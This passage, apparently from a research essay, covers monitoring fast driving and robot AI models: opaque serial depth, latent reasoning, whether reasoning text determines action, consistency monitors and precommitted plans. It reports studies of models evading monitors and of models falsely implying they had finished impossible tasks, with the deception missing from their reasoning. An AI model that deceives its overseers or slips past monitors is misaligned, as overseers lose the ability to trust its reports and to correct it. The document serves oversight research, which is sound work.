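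A model with no time to write gets one pass through its layers. It can do many computations in parallel, such as examining every part of an image at once, but only a limited number in sequence. This is a handicap in planning, where each step depends on the result of the last. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, cite a result from complexity theory that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve general planning problems with uncertain outcomes once the problems are large enough. The result doesn't specify how large, and planning six seconds of driving may well be a small enough problem for a single pass.

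### Counting the unreadable steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also quantify the argument with a measure called *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable step. To calculate it, they break the computation into simple operations on one or two numbers each, and let operations that don't depend on each other run at the same time. The published figures are upper bounds, because there may be a shorter way to compute the same function.

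Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and replaces negative results with zero (1 step), for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the results in pairs (2) and replaces negative results with zero (1), for a depth of 4.
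- The output unit multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds the results in pairs (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise it only to 11, because the extra units work in parallel.

Now suppose the network runs six times, taking its own output as the next input. If the output is a number that nobody can interpret, the longest unreadable chain is 6 × 9 = 54. If each pass ends in a readable word, the depth stays at 9 however often the network runs. In general:

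opaque serial depth ≈ unreadable passes in a row × depth of one pass

The depth is much higher for real models. Gemma 3 1B, a Google language model with a billion parameters, has a depth of at most 4,490, and the 27-billion-parameter version has a depth of at most 11,662.

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, also from Google, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over up to 48 passes. If the intermediate drafts are readable, its depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). If they are not, its depth is up to about 48 times as great, though the model usually stops after 12 to 16 passes. The path network in NVIDIA's driving model also revises its output repeatedly. People could inspect its intermediate paths, but these are only rougher versions of the final path and don't explain it,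 so it seems safer to count those passes as opaque.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it from material that people understand, and if developers have not added tokens without a clear meaning or changed the model to treat the text as another kind of data. Text still counts if later training has made it hard to follow, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the reasoning. The advantage is that an engineer can calculate the depth from the design before training begins. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to report this depth, with outside verification. It also suggests measuring what models can do without written reasoning, as an additional or alternative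 check.

### What the best models can do without writing

The newest such measurements are for GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the task length, in human working time, at which the model fails half the time when it must answer without reasoning text. This length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the full range is 8 minutes to an hour because Astra solved so much of the test set that its limit is hard to estimate precisely. The UK AI Security Institute estimates 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that require several sequential steps, such as puzzles and chains of look-ups.

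Part of the explanation may be the model's design. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its internal numbers through the same block of layers several times before writing anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this could still be two or three times the depth of OpenAI's previous models. That increase is modest compared with what latent reasoning allows, so a model can do a good deal of reasoning within the limit on a single pass.

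These figures come from Astra, a frontier model that runs in data centres, and don't transfer directly to the models that drive cars and robots, which are usually much smaller. Scores on text puzzles are also weak evidence of how far ahead a robot arm can plan. But overseers should not assume that a model with no time to write is too simple to plan. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and that the risk of it evading monitors may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

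### Robots with latent reasoning

Some robot developers add unreadable steps on purpose. *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) replaced about 250 tokens of written reasoning with six latent vectors, lists of numbers that the model produces one after another. This cut latency by up to 89.3%, but that figure compares a model of 3 billion parameters with one of 7 billion. Fast-ThinkAct was seven times as fast as a written-reasoning model of its own size, a reduction of about 86%. It was also slightly more successful than the earlier model, at 65.7% against 62.4% on the easier version of a set of two-armed tasks.

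A latent step takes a pass through the network, just as a token does, so the model saves time by taking fewer steps. Six latent steps can replace 250 tokens because a vector has room for much more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, whereas a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each has room for about 33,000 bits.

Six latent steps in a row make the unreadable chain at least six times as long as it would be in a single pass. But latent reasoning does not always lengthen the chain. The robot model DualCoT-VLA, for example, fills all its latent slots in one pass.

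Huang and colleagues also trained a small language model to turn Fast-ThinkAct's latents into text. Operators can run it if they want an explanation, but the researchers warn that it sometimes produces plausible but inaccurate descriptions. The robot doesn't use this text, so an error in it won't affect the movement but could mislead a monitor. The main model also predicts five points along the gripper's path, which may be more useful for checking the robot because the network that computes the movement draws on the same internal numbers.

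*LaST0* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses latent steps to predict the near future. For each of four upcoming moments, the model produces one vector for the camera image, one for the 3D shape of the scene and one for the robot's state. A slower part of the model refreshes these 12 vectors every four actions, and a faster part uses the latest set to compute each action. The model ran at 15.4 actions per second, compared with 1.1 for a model that first generates an image of the future scene. In simulation, the latent vectors raised the success rate from 68% to 82%.

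Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for the depth of one pass through a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ sequence length + 17)

LaST0's language model has 24 layers and a width of 2,048. With about 1,000 tokens of input, the formula gives a depth of roughly 1,700 for one pass, and so about 20,000 for 12 passes in a row. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. This small robot model therefore has room for a longer unreadable chain than the largest open language models, but that doesn't make it better at reasoning. LaST0's training pushes each vector towards a specific prediction about the scene or the robot, and Liu and colleagues found no significant benefit from using more vectors for each moment.

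### Memory between control cycles

Deadlines limit latent reasoning too, because every pass takes time. At 1.75 milliseconds per pass, NVIDIA's driving model could fit about 40 latent steps into its 100-millisecond deadline, the same as the number of tokens it could fit.

This limit applies only within one control cycle. If the system carries unreadable numbers over to the next cycle, it can continue its reasoning there. At ten cycles a second, the tiny network with a depth of 9 would make 600 passes in a minute of driving and reach a depth of 5,400. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the network's design sets no upper limit on depth when a model can repeatedly read from an opaque memory, process the contents and write back. Depth grows more slowly if each layer passes its state only to the same layer in the next cycle, because each cycle then adds about one layer to the longest chain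 instead of a whole pass.

LaST0 doesn't appear to accumulate reasoning in this way, since its slower part works from the instruction and a new image each time. But memory is useful in a vehicle, for example for tracking a cyclist who has disappeared behind a van. Developers can keep this memory readable, as TacitVLA does in long tasks by storing its progress as text. They could also clear an opaque memory at regular intervals, so that reasoning could accumulate only over the cycles between clearings.

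### Strategies learned in training

A model does not need to work out a strategy at the moment of action if it has already learned one in training. For instance, a trading model rewarded for profit might learn that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them moves the price in its favour. To use this trick, it only has to recognise a suitable moment, and a single pass may be enough for that.

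Sheffield and colleagues point out that developers can train a model to compress several written steps into one pass without changing its depth, so depth doesn't measure this kind of learning. By training on a deeper model's output, a shallow model may also learn skills it could not have developed alone. This matters for driving because NVIDIA recommends its large models as teachers for compact ones. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies disclose when they train on the output of models with high opaque depth.

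*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, found that simple misbehaviour can leave no trace even when a model reasons in writing. They gave OpenAI's models tasks that were impossible because tools failed or essential information was missing. Some models falsely implied they had finished, and in some of these cases the monitor found no sign of the deception in the written reasoning. The models only had to lie about the result, which probably required no reasoning in writing.

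For fast systems, the necessity argument therefore offers some reassurance against a complicated deception that the model invents within one cycle, but none against mistakes, shortcuts or strategies learned in training, which seem more likely in a car or a robot arm.

### Longer reasoning is easier to monitor

Even when a system has time to write something, a short text may not be enough. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduces 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can identify what a model did or why. One uses impossible programming tasks, so that a model can pass the tests only by cheating. For most evaluations, the score is:

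score = share of real cases flagged × share of other cases correctly not flagged

A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25. Scores generally rose with the length of the reasoning, and monitors given only the reasoning did much better than those given only the actions. Guan and colleagues found monitorability "generally quite low" when the reasoning was short or the monitor had only the actions, though asking the model follow-up questions helped. NVIDIA's model can write 40 tokens before its deadline, which is probably too few for this kind of monitoring to work well.

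OpenAI also compared models of different sizes. Instead of running a large model with little reasoning, a developer could run a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model was nearly as capable and easier to monitor, but used more computing power overall. One likely reason it was easier to monitor is that a larger model can do more of its reasoning inside each pass, so less of it appears in the text.

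OpenAI did not consider how long the smaller model takes to respond, and a fast system can make this exchange only if the smaller model responds in time. Suppose a smaller version of NVIDIA's driving model ran twice as fast at every stage. It could write about 97 tokens within 100 milliseconds instead of 40, so the exchange would work only if it needed no more than about 2.4 times as much text to match the larger model's driving. OpenAI measured capability on mathematics, science and programming, and trained each model only once, so a developer would have to test whether the exchange works for driving.

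## Whether the reasoning text explains the action

Suppose a driving model finishes its two sentences before the deadline and writes that it will slow down for a pedestrian. The car may not slow down, or it may slow down for another reason, but an overseer who reads the text will probably conclude that the car is about to slow down because of the pedestrian.

Three properties of reasoning text are easy to confuse:

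- *The text improves performance.* The model drives better when it writes than when it doesn't.
- *The text matches the action.* The model writes that it will change lanes, and its planned path changes lanes.
- *The text determines the action.* With different text, the model would have planned a correspondingly different path.

Reasoning text can improve a model's driving, agree with the path it chooses, or determine that path, but none of these guarantees another. Writing the text gives the model extra computation, which could improve its driving whatever the words are. The text and path can agree because the model derives both from the same images. And if the text does determine the path, wrong text will make the driving worse.

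Testing whether text improves performance is fairly easy. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), two NVIDIA researchers, ran Alpamayo 1 on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, once with its full text and once with a limit of one token. Averaged over clear and degraded camera images, the planned path was off by 2.06 metres with the full text and 2.33 metres with the limit. They note that stronger evidence would need further controls, such as having the model write the same number of meaningless tokens. Their result shows that writing helps, but not that the content of the text affects the path.

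### Editing the text and measuring the path

To find out whether text determines the action, researchers change the text and keep everything else the same. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving models at KAIST, a South Korean university. Their test has six steps:

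1. Run the model on a scene and keep its text and path.
2. Feed the model's own text back in unchanged, to check that the procedure works.
3. Change the driving decision in the text, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right. Have the model compute a new path from the same images and the same random seed.
4. Measure the average distance between the new path and the original.
5. Do the same with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, and subtract that distance. This removes the effect of mere rewording.
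6. Blank the cameras, measure how far the path moves, and use that distance as the scale.

In short:

effect of meaning = (shift after edit − shift after paraphrase) ÷ shift after blanking the cameras

Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path 0.64 metres further than a paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 metres, so the effect of the rewrite is 19% of the effect of blanking. The table gives the same measure for each model and edit. "Filler" means replacing the words with the same length of dots. ORION is an open model that answers three rounds of questions about the scene before it plans, and its row comes from a different set of scenes.

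| Model | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Text deleted | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19% | 18% | 14% | 0% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1 | 15% | 3% | 2% | 7% | 1% |
| AutoVLA | 10% | 1% | 4% | 26% | 17% |
| ORION | −1% | 4% | 1% | 7% | 8% |

Only Alpamayo 1.5 responds to all three changes of meaning. AutoVLA's action depends mostly on whether any text is present, and much less on which decision the text contains. An instruction to do something else affects ORION no more than a paraphrase does.

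Manalu and colleagues read even the 14 to 19% for Alpamayo 1.5 as a weak link. That seems a little harsh, because blank cameras remove nearly everything the model knows about the road, and no single sentence should matter as much. Rewriting the decision also moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did, which is over half the width of a typical lane. The text clearly influences the path, though much less than the images do.

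A small shift in the path isn't always a fault, either. A model that sees a pedestrian should not drive on because someone edited its text to state that the road is clear. The test can also miss text that is accurate but doesn't cause the action. For example, TacitVLA blocks the link from its text to its action network, so editing the text could not change the path, but the text might still describe the right reason for it.

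### Text that matches without determining

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited text matched their paths. For each scene in which a model's text committed to going left or right, they noted the side on which the path ended. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo 1's in 59 of 121, both no better than chance.

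So AutoVLA's path usually matches its written reasoning, but changing the reasoning has little effect on the path. The two probably match because both are based on the same scene. An overseer could use such text to predict the car's next move, but not to find out why the car makes it.

The way the paths were measured may partly explain the low figures for the Alpamayo models. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended a median of seven metres apart, so many were probably turns, where the direction is obvious. Alpamayo often writes about small nudges around an obstacle, which a bend in the road can hide. In one example from *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left to avoid a bin. Its path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road bent right, but within its lane the car had moved 1.5 metres to the left, as stated.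 If Manalu and colleagues' endpoints include the bend of the road, as their description suggests, some of the 84 apparent contradictions may be nudges like this one.

In another test, the researchers took the object the model had named as its reason, erased it from the camera images, and reran the model. The new text no longer cited the erased object, which is encouraging because it shows that the text responds to the scene. However, the planned path did not always change with the text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its text from nudging right to nudging left but planned nearly the same path.

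### Why studies disagree

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found a much stronger link between text and action in the same model. They put Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty street in the driving simulator CARLA and replaced its text at every step with a warning about a car. After 5.9 seconds, the vehicle had travelled 20 metres less than it did with its own text. On a second street, the model wrote about speed bumps and animals that were not there, kept getting stuck, and failed to finish the route in all four attempts. It finished every time when the researchers gave it text about accelerating.

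They then placed obstacles in the simulated road and replaced the text with a statement that the road was clear. The car had always stopped when it used its own text, but with the false text it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the centre in three out of four. It still stopped every time for a stationary car that filled the lane. The text overrode the visual input only when the obstacle was less prominent.

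ORION's results were quite different. One of its own texts made it plan a shorter path in 82% of steps. The same words in random order had the same effect, and the single word "depicts", repeated, had nearly twice the effect. Yet ORION's stated changes of speed matched its actual ones more often than Alpamayo's did. This is partly because Alpamayo brakes early and then keeps writing that it should slow down when it has almost stopped, which counts as a mismatch.

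Nguyen and colleagues and Manalu and colleagues therefore agree on the main point, that meaning affects the path in Alpamayo 1.5 and hardly at all in ORION. The size of the effect differs for at least two reasons:

- Manalu and colleagues edited one decision at a time. In CARLA, a single false warning shortened the next two seconds of the path by only 0.39 metres. The 20 metres accumulated because the warning returned at every step.
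- Alpamayo learned from real footage, and CARLA's images look different. The model probably sees less well there and relies more on the text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It tested 13 models, ten of them built for driving, on which things in a scene affect the car. The benchmark sorts what the cameras show into three groups. A green light is *active* if the car is moving because of it. A pedestrian waiting at a crossing is *dormant*, since the car would have to react if the pedestrian stepped out. A parked vehicle well off the car's path is a *distractor*. The benchmark has 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red.

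The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four scored below random guessing. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than general-purpose models with the same language backbone. For 1,000 of the questions, the researchers constructed the path the car should take in the changed scene. Models that answered more accurately did not tend to produce better paths. Most models either overreacted to the imagined change or drove as if nothing had changed.

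Priyadershi and Frtunikj, by contrast, found that the text and the path are closely linked. They added noise, fog, darkness or glare to camera images and compared the results with those for clean images. The path shifted by 4.1 metres on their measure when the text stayed exactly the same, and by 21.8 metres when any word changed. These figures combine all 64 points of the path. Spread evenly, they come to about 0.5 and 2.7 metres per point.

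These two results are compatible because they answer different questions. *CausalDriveBench* compares models with one another and describes the changed scene only in words. A model may fail because it can't plan for an imagined red light while its cameras show a green one, even if its ordinary text influences its path. *Lost in Fog* compares a single model with itself. Bad images can disturb the text and the path separately, so the two may change together without either affecting the other. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational for this reason. Neither study edits the text while keeping the images fixed. The two studies that do are better evidence of what determines the action.

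### Checking the path against the text

Text can help catch errors even if it doesn't determine the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested the simplest alarm of this kind, which goes off when degraded images change the text. It caught 65% of the large shifts in the path and went off in 10% of the other cases. But it needs a clean copy of the same images for comparison, which a car in fog doesn't have. The researchers suggest comparing the text from one moment to the next instead, but have not tested this. The wording alone didn't help, since the model wrote that the lane was clear just as confidently when the images were degraded.

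A consistency monitor compares the path with the text that came with it, so it doesn't need a clean copy. Yu and colleagues at the University of Virginia tested this on 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5. The pairs come from a simulator that reconstructs real drives.

They first checked whether each text was reliable enough to compare with the action. A text counted as reliable if its claims about the scene were true, the manoeuvre was safe and the reasons made sense. Of the 150 texts, 50 failed. In 43 of those, the model had described something that the images did not support, such as a vehicle directly ahead that was really in the next lane. Texts about keeping to the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases. Texts about changing lanes, where an overseer would most want an explanation, were the least reliable, passing in only 16 of 42 cases.

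Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 came with a path that did not match the text. The car might stay in its lane after the model wrote that it would change lanes, or only slow down after the model wrote that it would stop.

Yu and colleagues built monitors to find these 26 automatically. The simplest searches the text for about 200 known phrases and compares them with labels, such as "accelerate", that it derives from the path. The others have an AI judge score how well the text and the path agree, from 1 to 5, and raise an alarm if the score is 1 or 2. As the example of the bin showed, a judge given only coordinates can mistake a bend for a change of direction, so the best version also uses a detailed map to work out how far the car is from the centre of its lane.

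They summarise accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a monitor catches most real cases and raises few false alarms:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases the monitor catches. All the judges in the table use the lane information. Without it, they scored between 0.56 and 0.62.

| Monitor | Inconsistent paths caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 | Typical time per check |
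|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 9 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.002 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

The model produces a new plan every 0.1 seconds. In the time DeepSeek's model takes to judge one plan, the car receives about 37 more and, at 50 kilometres an hour, travels 52 metres. Most of the delay comes from the monitor's written reasoning, about 690 tokens per check, so the monitor, like the model it watches, is too slow when it reasons in writing. Jev 1.14 avoids this delay by generating no text. It returns a probability for each possible score and completes nearly ten checks a second, even over a network connection.

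That is fast enough to keep up, but each check takes about as long as a control cycle and can't begin until the text and path are ready, so the alarm comes about one cycle late. This delay is tolerable for a lane change that takes several seconds, but less so for a swerve. Accuracy is a bigger problem, because Jev wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 consistent plans, and a car can't brake for that many false alarms.

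Stricter alarm rules reduce false alarms but catch fewer inconsistencies. Requiring two alarms in a row raised the Qwen judge's precision from 58% to 88% but lowered its recall from 88% to 60%. Acting only on the lowest score gave a precision of 77 to 88% across the judges but caught only 27 to 42% of the inconsistencies. Yu and colleagues suggest a strict setting like this for disruptive responses, such as switching to a fallback manoeuvre, and a looser one for logging plans that people can review later.

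### Inconsistency as a sign of danger

A mismatch between text and path is not always dangerous. The model may write that it will stop and then roll slowly past a harmless spot. Yu and colleagues therefore had people judge separately whether each path was safe. Of the 100 paths with reliable texts, 26 were inconsistent with the text, and 7 of those were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 consistent paths (3%). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but nine unsafe paths are too few to estimate its size precisely.

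When given lane information, the monitor flagged all seven unsafe inconsistent paths, whichever judge it used. The version with Opus 5.5 also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths. A simple alarm that went off whenever another road user was within two seconds' reach caught four of the nine unsafe paths and raised 33 false alarms. The judges flagged between 7 and 10 of 15 further unsafe paths that the researchers picked from hazardous scenes.

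However, the test leaves out eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set of 150. Those eight came with unreliable text, and Yu and colleagues removed such pairs by hand before testing the monitors. Nobody would do this filtering for a monitor in a car. If the model writes that the lane is clear when it isn't, and then drives ahead, the text and path are consistent.

The monitor also lacks information about other road users, so it can't properly check a stated intention to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. The researchers tested it on recorded plans, so it is still unknown whether acting on its alarms would make driving safer. At present, a consistency monitor looks more useful for finding cases worth reviewing than for deciding when to brake.

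### Training for faithful text

Better training might make the text more faithful, and the Alpamayo models provide some evidence for this. Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between text and action, and both intervention studies found that it responds more strongly to the meaning of its text than Alpamayo 1 does. Nguyen and colleagues put the difference at three to five times and attribute it to this training. They also mention that the newer model has a stronger backbone and more training data, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

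Rewarding agreement with the final action leaves the rest of the text unchecked. A model could invent an obstacle, write that it will brake and then brake. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, therefore check five links in the chain:

- from the images to the description of the scene
- from the description to the justification
- from the justification to the stated decision
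- from the decision to the path
- from the justification directly to the path

They trained a small model, called Pinocchio, to judge each link, using labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then trained a driving model with a reward for an accurate path and for every link that Pinocchio accepted. The driving model was trained on American roads and tested on German ones, where all five links held in 61.4% of cases. A model rewarded only for path accuracy reached 43.4%, and one whose reward compared its reasoning with an expert's reached 57.5%. The model trained with Pinocchio had a path error about 4% larger than the model rewarded only for accuracy.

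Gemini produced these percentages and also supplied Pinocchio's training labels, so some of the gain may reflect text that suits Gemini's judgement, although Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in most cases. Foutter and colleagues also tested the models on 66 scenes into which they had painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists. Their model both recognised the hazard and acted accordingly in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference is too small to show an advantage, and both models did poorly.

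Consistency between the reasoning text and the action is necessary for faithful reasoning but not sufficient. A model can write sound reasons and still compute its path without using them. Only an intervention test on the trained model could show whether the path depends on the text.

Another approach is to change where the training text comes from. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA's training data already ties each text to a specific driving decision and leaves out causes that only appear later in the recording. But these texts are still outside accounts of why a driver acted. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses conventional planning programs as the drivers. These programs follow explicit rules, and their reasons are on record. One generates several candidate paths, rejects those that fail a safety check, scores the rest and picks the best.

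Gao and colleagues recorded these steps in simulation and turned them into text with four parts: the scene, the rule or constraint in force, the candidates and the decision. They then trained a model with four billion parameters to produce both this text and the planner's path. With three cameras, its average error over three seconds was 0.26 metres, against 0.47 metres for a version that learned only the path. A version trained on shorter text, which gave the decision but not how the planner had reached it, had an error of 0.28 metres. A model working to a deadline can therefore get most of the benefit without writing long text.

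The text accurately records what the planner did, but not necessarily what the trained model does. The model is a neural network that has learned to imitate both the planner's path and its reasons, and it may produce the path without using the reasons. The lower error shows that the text improves performance, but testing whether the text determines the path would require editing it and checking whether the path changes, as Manalu and colleagues did with other models.

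If training ties the path to the text, errors in the text become more dangerous. The collisions in CARLA happened because Alpamayo 1.5 acted on a false statement that the road was clear, and the model also generates false statements itself. ORION is less exposed to such errors, but its text explains its actions poorly. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking the text for invented objects before the path network uses it, or limiting how far the text can influence safety-critical decisions. The check may take more time than a fast system has. Limiting the text's influence would protect pedestrians from errors in the text, but the text would then no longer fully explain what the car did in an emergency.

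## Plans fixed in advance

An overseer who can't rely on what an AI writes as it acts may be able to check the action against something written earlier. In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres across Mars, and another 246 metres two days later, on routes planned by Anthropic's AI model Claude. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody on Earth can steer it. According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), its engineers first ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that they made minor changes. For example, ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples more clearly at one narrow corridor, so the engineers split the route into finer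 steps there.

The route is a *precommitted plan*. Such a plan helps with oversight only if it is ready early enough for someone to review and the system is bound to it firmly enough that any departure is noticeable. The plan doesn't have to include reasons. The engineers could check that the route avoided the sand without knowing why Claude chose it.

Precommitted plans take four main forms:

| Form | What it fixes | Example | Time available for review |
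|---|---|---|---|
| Action chunk | A short sequence of movements | A robot arm's next 16 movements | Usually under a second |
| Branching plan | A response to each foreseen event | One path if the other driver yields, another if not | Until the system replans |
| Fixed decision rule | An action for every situation the rule covers | A security playbook | Days or more |
| High-level plan | Goals or waypoints, but not the movements between them | The rover's route | From a fraction of a second to days |

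### How long a plan binds

A review can prevent something only if it finishes before the system acts on the plan or replaces it. If the system starts on its plan at once, the number of actions that a review can still stop is:

actions left = actions carried out before replanning − review time ÷ time per action

The driving model in the *TacitVLA* tests outputs 64 positions, a tenth of a second apart, so each path covers 6.4 seconds. But the model replans every 0.1 seconds, so the car carries out only the first step of each path. At 25 metres per second, the path is 160 metres long, but the car is committed to only the first 2.5 metres, and the rest is a forecast. Even the quickest judge in the driving tests takes about 0.1 seconds, so a check that fast would finish too late to stop that step.

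The forecast still has some value. On a quiet road, successive forecasts probably agree, so a sudden change between two of them may justify an alarm. But the forecast doesn't bind the model to a path, so an overseer's approval of it does little to constrain the path the model takes.

In the same study, a robot doing counting tasks predicts 20 movements and carries out 16, one every 50 milliseconds, before it plans again, so it follows each plan for 0.8 seconds. A check that takes 0.1 seconds could still stop 14 of the 16 movements. On the longer arm tasks, where each plan lasts 7 to 11 seconds, even a judge that reasons in writing for 3.75 seconds would finish in time to stop part of the plan.

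The system could also wait for approval before it starts, as the rover does. Every action then gets a review, but the review adds latency.

### What commitment costs

A robot that has committed to a plan reacts late. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) shows that an action can depend on an image as old as the computing delay plus the time the robot spends on one chunk. For the counting robot, the image can be 127 + 800 milliseconds old, or about 0.93 seconds. The driving model's worst case is about 0.23 seconds.

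In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a robot model called π0.5 on two sets of simulated tasks with moving objects. The model succeeded most often when it predicted motion in chunks of about one second. With longer chunks, the robot kept following a plan made before the object moved. They also had a real arm pick a cube from a conveyor belt moving at 5 centimetres per second. The best method succeeded in 2 of 15 trials at 20 actions per second and in 14 of 15 at 30, because the robot finished the same chunk sooner and the cube had less time to move.

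Pausing also lowered the success rate. With ten actions per chunk, policies that stopped the arm while computing the next chunk succeeded in 20% of the conveyor trials, compared with 60 to 75% for methods that computed while the arm moved. A robot that stopped to wait for a reviewer would face the same problem.

Replanning more often did not always help. One version of the model barely moved at the start of each chunk. If it replanned too soon, the scene had hardly changed, so it predicted the same slow start and never got going. It did best with 15 actions per chunk.

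Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, offer a broader explanation of why robots benefit from committing to a plan. Most robot models see only the last one or two images, but they learn from people, who remember what they have been doing. A person may pause before picking up a table leg. The robot copies the pause but can't tell how long it has been waiting, so it may hover over the leg until time runs out. If it commits to a long chunk of actions instead, the later actions in the chunk move it past the pause.

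Zeng and colleagues then gave the models more memory. On a furniture-assembly task, a model with two images in memory did best when it carried out six actions at a time. With 16 or 20 images, the best number was one or two. With 1,000 training demonstrations, the best long-memory models replanned at least every three actions and succeeded in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for the best short-memory model. The same shift appeared on two real tasks, dispensing a single pill and sliding paper into a tight bag.

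Robots commit to a chunk of actions for most of a second partly to make up for poor memory, so developers who fix the memory will have a reason to drop the commitment. Overseers would then lose the time they hoped to have for reviewing each chunk. Some developers already vary the length of the commitment. In *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026), the robot commits for longer while reaching towards an object than while grasping or placing it, so a reviewer has the least time when contact occurs.

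### Real-time chunking

When a robot computes its next chunk while moving, that chunk may also conflict with the current one. Suppose the current chunk takes the arm over an obstacle, and the next one, computed from a newer image, takes it underneath. Either path works, but switching halfway makes the arm jerk, and averaging the two may send it into the obstacle.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solve this with *real-time chunking*:

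1. While the robot carries out one chunk, the model starts to compute the next from the latest images.
2. Some actions from the old chunk will happen before the new one is ready. The model freezes these and treats them as the start of the new chunk.
3. Where the two chunks overlap after that, the model keeps the new actions close to the old ones, but less strictly the further ahead they are.
4. Beyond the end of the old chunk, it plans freely.

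The two-armed robot planned chunks of 50 actions, 20 milliseconds apart. With its ordinary delay, it froze about six actions, or 0.12 seconds of motion. With 200 milliseconds of added delay, it froze about 16, or 0.32 seconds. Across six tasks, such as lighting a candle and making a bed, the added delay did not slow the robot's work. A robot that paused between chunks slowed down as the delay grew, and the averaging methods shook the arms so hard that they triggered the protective stop.

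A slow model therefore commits the robot to some actions in advance, whether or not anyone wants it to. During those 0.12 to 0.32 seconds, the robot will carry out actions that are already known, unless something outside the model intervenes. That is enough time for a simple automatic check of the later actions, but not much else. In simulation, real-time chunking worked better the more often it replanned, so the method gives developers no reason to commit to actions for longer than the delay requires.

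### Branches and fixed rules

A plan can cover surprises if it includes responses to them in advance. In driving, researchers call this a contingency plan. *CoPlanner* (2025) defines it as one short path that suits every plausible future, followed by branches that the car chooses between once it is clearer which future is happening. For example, the car might slow a little while it is unclear whether the car ahead will merge, and decide later whether to brake.

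The difficulty is the number of branches. Three independent yes-or-no events give up to 2³ = 8 combinations, and ten give 1,024. It gets worse if the events can recur:

branches = (outcomes per step)^(number of steps)

If three other drivers may each yield or not at every step, each step has eight possible outcomes, and six steps produce 262,144 branches. No person could review that many, and a car's computer would struggle to plan them.

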